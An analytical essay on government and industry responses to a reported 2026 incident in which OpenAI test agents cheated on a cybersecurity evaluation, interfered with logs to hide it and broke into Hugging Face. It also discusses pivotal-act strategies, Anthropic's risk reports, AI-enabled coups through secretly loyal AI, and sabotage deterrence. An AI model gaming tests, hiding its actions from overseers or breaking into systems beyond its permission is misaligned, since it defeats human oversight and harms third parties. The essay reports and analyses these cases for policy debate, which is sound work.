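In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 10,000 AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, later described the test to a Senate subcommittee, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). About 1,200 of the agents communicated through a message board, where they swapped over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had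 found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, in part by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of the more ambitious goal of hiding the cheating.

OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, said at the hearing that this and similar incidents "are our warning shots."

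The break-in was sudden, came before any catastrophe, and politicians noticed it. It also resembles the event that *What convincing warning shot* described, because the agents got past security measures and concealed what they had done. But the test had prompted them to look for advanced ways to exploit computers, so a sceptic can say that they took their assigned task too far. The warning was clear to specialists, but nobody died, and most people outside the industry had no reason to feel personally threatened.

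### What Congress did

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill targets AI that can cause catastrophic harm. Members of Congress rarely write a bill in two days, so Lieu and Moran had probably started before the disclosure. If so, the bill is a small example of how preparation lets people make use of a shock.

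Under the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other agencies. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. They would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

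This resembles the off switch that MIRI asked for in 2024 but is much narrower, because the government could stop a particular system but not the whole field. The bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train, a company offers it to others, and its operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The secret AGI project that Yudkowsky described in 2017 would sell nothing, so the bill would not cover it. A fine of $20 million a day comes to about $7.3 billion a year, which might not deter a company that thought it was about to win a race to AGI.

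The bill would probably not have applied to the break-in either. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the July agents, which ran on a model OpenAI had not released, were taking a test. Congress could fix this with a few words. The gap matters because AI developers use their most powerful systems internally before anyone else does.

Another bill introduced the same day, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the break-in, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill as introduced would also stop states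 from imposing new duties in the same areas. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised text by the end of the month.

Neither bill has become law. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Its prospects had improved a little because Democrats, who will control the House from January, had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before January.

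Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made a much stronger proposal in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason* in November 2026, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain features thought to lead to it, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The bill is closer than the others to what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, but it would bind only the United States, and it has not passed either. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

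ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Democratic and Republican senators also separately demanded information from OpenAI. The Republican Josh Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing Hawley's subcommittee held on 30 September.

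The race with China shaped much of the discussion at the hearing. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue AI agents run loose in its own economy. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that many incidents may never become public, so officials do not know how many warnings they have already had.

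Courts can act without waiting for Congress. On 29 September a legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a judge to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the case was without merit. On 16 November California filed its own lawsuit over the break-in, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, thought existing laws might well apply to the incident but warned that relying on them would produce a lot of confusing case law. He preferred a new statute and said the country could not wait years for one. A court order would only bar OpenAI from breaking into other people's computers, and an AGI could become dangerous before it breaks into anything.

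### What the White House did

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed an accord with them. The signatories included Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' findings.

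The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Independent auditors could help considerably if companies give them full access, and a board committee would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned it. But the accord lets companies ignore the auditors' findings.

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence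 Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Because its first aim is to keep America ahead, the task force could as easily speed AI up as make it safer.

Trump's statements on AI varied that autumn, so any one of them was a poor guide to the government's position. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes any form of robust regulation, Bloomberg reported.

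### Europe and China

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce the most serious risks and to report serious incidents. California also passed a law that year on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governments had thus imposed some duties without waiting for an incident like the July break-in, although these laws do not come close to halting AI development.

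In 2026 the EU relaxed another part of the Act with an amendment that took effect on 27 July. It postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, until December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The EU had been preparing the change long before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it is little evidence of how Europe responds to a warning. It does show that lawmakers can postpone binding duties before they apply.

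The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply in December 2026. The harm was easy to understand, it had identifiable victims, and no powerful industry defended it, and officials made a law quickly. None of those three conditions holds yet for loss of control over AI. The contrast supports the commenter on Soares's post who thought a government's response depends more on the kind of threat than on the government's general competence.

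China's language on AI risk grew stronger, but the country set no binding limit on superintelligence. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

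Ernst's objection depends on what China intends, and the essay is at least some evidence for Gallego's view, although it doesn't restrain anyone. If leaders in both countries came to share that fear, they would have much less reason to race, but their governments have not agreed to slow down.

### How much four months can show

Congress can act much faster than it did after the break-in. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. The break-in killed nobody, and by early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed it, neither house had passed a bill in response. This suggests that the size and horror of an event matter a great deal, and that a mild warning may not be enough to make a government act.

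The delay supports little more than that. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether governments respond properly to AI warnings. The chance of a binding federal law within four months of a mild incident might be 15% if they do and 2% if they don't. The absence of a law should then move that person only from 50% to about 46%, because a law so soon was unlikely either way. A law within that time would have moved them to about 88%. These figures are only illustrative, but any reasonable ones give the same pattern, so people would learn more from the Kill Switch Act passing than from it stalling.

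The content of a law matters as well as its date. A Kill Switch Act that still excluded internal testing would only weakly support Critch, because officials would have responded to the break-in with a measure that did not cover it. A verified agreement between the United States and China to limit training would be strong evidence against Soares's pessimism, even if it came years later.

A response that takes years may come too late, however. Major laws usually take six to ten years, so one prompted by the break-in would arrive between 2032 and 2036. Hobbhahn told the senators that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, or by late 2028. On those estimates, a government responding at its normal pace would be at least three years late.

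## Whether a small team could be able and trustworthy enough

The slowness of governments supports the case for a small team only if the team could do better. It would have to reach AGI before anyone else and know that its system was safe. It would then have more power than any government, and governments might try to stop it first.

### Safety problems that a small team would miss

The cryptographer Wei Dai began arguing against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI in 2004. He suggested then that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning for ways to raise human intelligence. Two decades later, Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, considered the defence that nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. He thought the plan was bad even on that assumption, for five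 reasons:

1. MIRI was relying on its own metaethics, a theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. It is risky to build a new or disputed philosophical theory into a powerful AI, even if the engineering works.
2. Some safety problems may be "illegible", meaning so obscure that the people deciding whether to launch an AI don't recognise them. A small team was unlikely to find them all in time.
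3. If the plan had worked, a small group would have gained the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan predictably inspired others to join the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and money.

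Wei Dai thought that, because of the hidden problems, a small team could never be confident enough to justify launching its AI. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make its work pointless, and only a reckless team would go ahead.

Suppose a design has twenty fatal flaws and a good team has a 90% chance of finding each one. The team will find all twenty only about 12% of the time. If a second, equally skilled team checks the design independently, the chance that they find every flaw between them rises to 82%, and a third team raises it to 98%. Outside review therefore helps a great deal, provided the reviewers don't share the first team's blind spots. But every reviewer could also leak the design, and Yudkowsky's adequate project depends on secrecy to keep its lead.

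One commenter, arguing partly as devil's advocate, replied that four of the five problems are unavoidable. The commenter argued that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and that even a large international project, a "CERN for AI", would also have to invent its own metaethics, ignore obscure safety problems, give its key staff the ability to seize power, and impose a terrible risk on people who had not agreed to it. If it waited for the world's consent, somebody else would build superintelligence first. The exception was the claim about the race. The commenter guessed that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had expected MIRI to fail, and thought MIRI's public warnings had done more to speed up AI than its plan to build one.

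The same commenter, who had not been around at the time, had understood MIRI's pitch to be that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. Listing the plan's faults would not answer that pitch, so Wei Dai needed to offer a better plan. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on it. The commenter doubted that this would help, because existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI.

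Another commenter would want a small team to carry out its plan, "including 'burn all the GPUs' or similar", if the team really had a solution, had checked everything several times and had found a sane and moral way to settle who would govern the result. The commenter thought that a team without a solution should not build the AI at all.

Wei Dai answered that a small team working quickly and in secret can't be trusted to have checked everything. Cryptographers have published security proofs that the whole research community could check, and someone has still broken the system years later because the proof rested on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is also simpler and much better understood than alignment. He asked whether anyone had written down the sane and moral process for settling governance, and nobody in the discussion produced one.

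The commenter thought this argument proved too much, because experts do build systems that are probably quite secure, as long as they state which attacks the guarantee covers. That is true, but much of cryptographers' confidence comes from letting strangers attack their work for years. A secret project would lack that outside testing, and it couldn't fix a mistake after its AI had killed everyone.

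Wei Dai also noticed that this commenter had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. The commenter saw no contradiction, arguing that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Many teams could reason this way at once, each believing that the others had forced it to build.

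MIRI's history gives some support to the case for a small team. A commenter in the discussion quoted a prediction Carl Shulman had made fourteen years earlier. Shulman expected a small team to hold itself to very high standards of proof, and thought a main purpose of having one was that it could "actually stop and abandon" research it could not show to be safe. The commenter thought MIRI had done this when it wound down its secret research. But MIRI stopped because the research was failing. It would be harder for a team to stop when its AI seemed to work, a few doubts remained and a competitor was six months behind. MIRI never reached that point, which Wei Dai considered lucky. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, and that MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world if its ideas had almost worked.

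He mainly criticized the plan for a Sovereign, and said he would press his point about metaethics less against a task AGI. His point about hidden flaws applies to both. One commenter recalled, but wasn't sure, that MIRI deliberately gave up the Sovereign plan around 2016.

### The companies of 2026

In 2008 Yudkowsky favoured local strategies partly because raising a hundred million dollars is easier than changing world politics. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that company alone had made deals for $500 billion of computing power by October 2026, five thousand times as much. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list of complaints in which he gave the figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that such deals were ordinary business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had already described the company in July as heading for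 a stock-market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars.

A small nonprofit can't compete with that unless AGI depends much more on ideas than on computers. The commenter who defended MIRI's old plan believed it does. If so, a few people might still build AGI first, but they would have to find the ideas before companies with thousands of researchers do, and keep those ideas secret. In 2026, the small team is more likely to be the handful of people who run one of the large companies.

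Anthropic is the most useful company to compare with Yudkowsky's conditions for an adequate project, because it presents itself as unusually concerned with safety and outsiders have examined it closely. It clearly fails his resource condition, a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors, because several companies are close together at the frontier. Its share sale also adds another group of owners with an interest in speed.

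In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

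This is a particular problem for a pivotal act. Anthropic's models were safe in July mainly because they were weak, and Yudkowsky's argument implies that no AI that weak could perform one.

Anthropic was fairly open about the gaps. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations including that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Each could hide a problem of the kind Wei Dai described.

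One such problem turned up that summer. An error had left Claude models connected to the internet during some cybersecurity tests, and they got into other people's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to show METR, it found a fourth in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but it might not have found the fourth incident so soon if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review. Yudkowsky's conditions also required that an AGI's computers have no connection to the outside world, and in these tests the staff wrongly believed there was no connection.

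Outside review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR got much more access for a second study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

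In 2017, Yudkowsky would have accepted Anthropic's reason for the redactions. But the public has to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed. A project secretive enough to protect its lead can give access to at most a few trusted inspectors, so everyone else has to trust them.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers also complained that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills and in February had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

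The signatories range from campaigners for a pause to Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, so they presumably disagree about what a safe company would look like. Their number and fame are not evidence that the charges are true. But Nate Soares, who also signed, defended the pivotal act in 2022, when he thought somebody would probably have to perform one. His signature suggests that he doesn't consider Anthropic suitable to perform one.

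The dropped commitments matter most here, because the ability to stop was Shulman's main reason for wanting a small team. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei had defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thought this worked far better if the company stayed at the frontier. He also listed measures that he said had cost Anthropic money, including support for California's AI safety law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz concluded that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

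Several of its competitors did worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. These reversals are a reason to treat the promises a company makes before it becomes powerful as weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

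### Fear of a dictatorship

People who set out to protect the world from somebody else's AGI have sometimes been unable to trust each other. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

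Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever and Brockman thought his behaviour in the negotiations showed that it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough, and left the board a few months later.

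The emails show that OpenAI's founders did not think good intentions were enough. The founders knew each other well and had started OpenAI partly because they feared somebody else would control AGI, yet two of them wanted a structure that would protect the world from the other two. The emails don't establish what Musk or Altman would have done with an AGI, because they come from a dispute in which everyone had something to gain.

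Such a structure failed its first serious test in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back and most of the directors were leaving. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, its legal authority was not enough to make the decision hold once the staff and investors opposed it.

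In that case the staff could overrule the board because the company needed them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI may remove this kind of check. In the past, anyone seizing a country needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and they could refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do the work of these soldiers and officials does not need their consent.

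Davidson and colleagues described three main mechanisms. The head of a state or company could replace people with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Someone who helps build AI systems could make them secretly loyal to one person, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to the next ones they design, so an army could come to rely on AI that secretly obeyed that person. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

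A pivotal act requires the last of these, because the team must be able to do something nobody else can resist. Secrecy makes the other two harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups. These measures would make a pivotal act by one company much harder. An AI that refuses to help a small group overpower everyone else would have to refuse an order to destroy the world's GPUs, unless its makers had made an exception. That exception would be dangerous because a would-be dictator could claim it too.

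### Soares's answer

Soares replied to this kind of worry in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He agreed that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He thought a healthy and competent international collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but he saw none. The job would therefore fall to whoever was in a position to prevent a catastrophe. He thought these people should stop the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He thought it would be a tragedy if any company, government or nation made its current values permanent, just as it would have been if the Romans had done so two thousand years ago.

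This is the reasoning behind the rule in MIRI's plan against making permanent decisions in haste. Under that rule, a pivotal act differs from a coup in its purpose, since the team is supposed to give people time to decide and then step back. But the team would keep its power while people decided, including the veto that Yudkowsky himself had warned about.

Soares was optimistic for several reasons. He thought humanity could take its time once nobody was about to destroy the world. The serious alignment researchers he knew all wanted to avoid imposing their own values. He also expected any group competent and sane enough to solve alignment to be more willing than most to give power back.

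Soares's last reason is the weakest. The skill needed to align an AI is mostly technical, and having it doesn't guarantee restraint. A person who sincerely wants to give up power can also keep finding reasons to delay. Soares was describing researchers who had no such power at the time, and the people who control an AGI may be executives rather than researchers. His first reason is better, because if a team makes no irreversible choices, its mistakes can be corrected later, provided somebody is able to do so.

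Scott Alexander had given a blunter defence in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He wrote that if "Dr. Evil" used a superintelligent AI, people should cry tears of joy, because they had no right to expect that anybody would control the first one. He was responding to Musk and Altman's worry that the wrong person might get hold of AI, and he thought disaster was much more likely to come from an AI that nobody controlled. In a later essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he doubted that it would matter much who held power after an aligned AI had transformed the world. He argued that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that the owner of such an AI would have no revolt to fear.

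Preferring a human dictator to extinction is reasonable, but the comparison assumes that those are the only two options. As Alexander points out, rulers treat people badly because they fear revolt, but they also treat people well because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An AI that removed the fear of revolt would also remove that need, so people would depend entirely on the ruler's kindness.

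### Whether other states would allow it

Even an able and trustworthy team has to convince armed governments that it is both, or hide from them. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argued that AI threatens national security, and that the armed forces of powerful countries would have to be very naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. A company's own government can send inspectors or take the company over, but foreign governments have fewer peaceful options.

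In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. The rivals would have good reason to act first, because they would be at that state's mercy if the bid succeeded and might all die if the state lost control of its AI. They could steal information about the project, disrupt its AI training with cyberattacks and, if that failed, bomb its data centres.

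Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the leading AI powers were already in it. They argued against a secret American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice a huge facility in the desert and respond. They wanted states to make the threat of sabotage stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on which steps would provoke an attack.

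If they are right, a pivotal act faces the same danger whether a state or a company attempts it. A rival government has no reason to care that a team intends only to burn GPUs and then step back, since it can't verify this and would lose its own AI anyway. The fear and racing that Critch predicted would also be more severe, because the frightened party would be a government with missiles.

The main objection to MAIM is that rivals may not notice a bid for superintelligence in time or be able to stop it. A country can count another's nuclear missiles from satellites, but the decisive step towards superintelligence might be a new idea tested inside a data centre that also runs ordinary chatbots. Sabotage may only delay a project that keeps copies of its work in many places. If a rival has a 50% chance of noticing a bid and a 50% chance of stopping one it notices, three in four bids will succeed,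 and a determined government might accept those odds.

The objection weakens the claim that a bid would certainly fail, but a bid would still be dangerous. A government that can't see what its rival is doing may attack a harmless project out of fear, or attack early because it expects to have no chance later. Secrecy therefore protects a team from sabotage only while nobody suspects it exists. The leading companies of 2026 lack that protection because their identities and the rough locations of their largest data centres are publicly known.

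### The same objections to a government project

Several of these objections apply just as strongly if a government builds the AGI. Officials are no better than a company at spotting safety problems that nobody has thought of, and a military project would probably let fewer outsiders look for them. Its staff would also have to build disputed philosophical views into the AI or rely on them when deciding how to use it. Davidson and colleagues included heads of state and military officials among the people most able to carry out an AI-enabled coup, and a president with an obedient AGI would already command the army. The MAIM objection is stronger against a government than against a company, because rivals would see a national project as a bid for dominance from the start.

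A government has advantages over a small team in funding and consent. It can pay for the computers without promising investors a return, and it can ban competing projects on its own territory, so domestic competitors give it less reason to hurry. In a democracy, voters and courts also have some claim to control what it does. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and an American project would impose the risk on everyone else without asking them.

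An international project would answer more of the objections. Governments that share control have less reason to sabotage the work, and each can watch the others for signs of a coup. The commenter who defended MIRI's old plan still expected a "CERN for AI" to do no better than MIRI would have, and probably much worse, because it would face the same technical problems with more bureaucracy. Going by the numerical example above, an international project would be more likely to catch hidden flaws, since member states could send separate teams to check the design, though the extra teams would help little if they had all learned alignment from the same few papers.

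Wei Dai concluded that people should try to pause or slow AI until they understand these problems better. Hidden flaws and disputed metaethics count against anyone who builds a superintelligence, but not against governments that agree not to build one. Those governments would still need the power to inspect data centres and punish cheats, which somebody could abuse, but they could use it without having to trust an untested AI.
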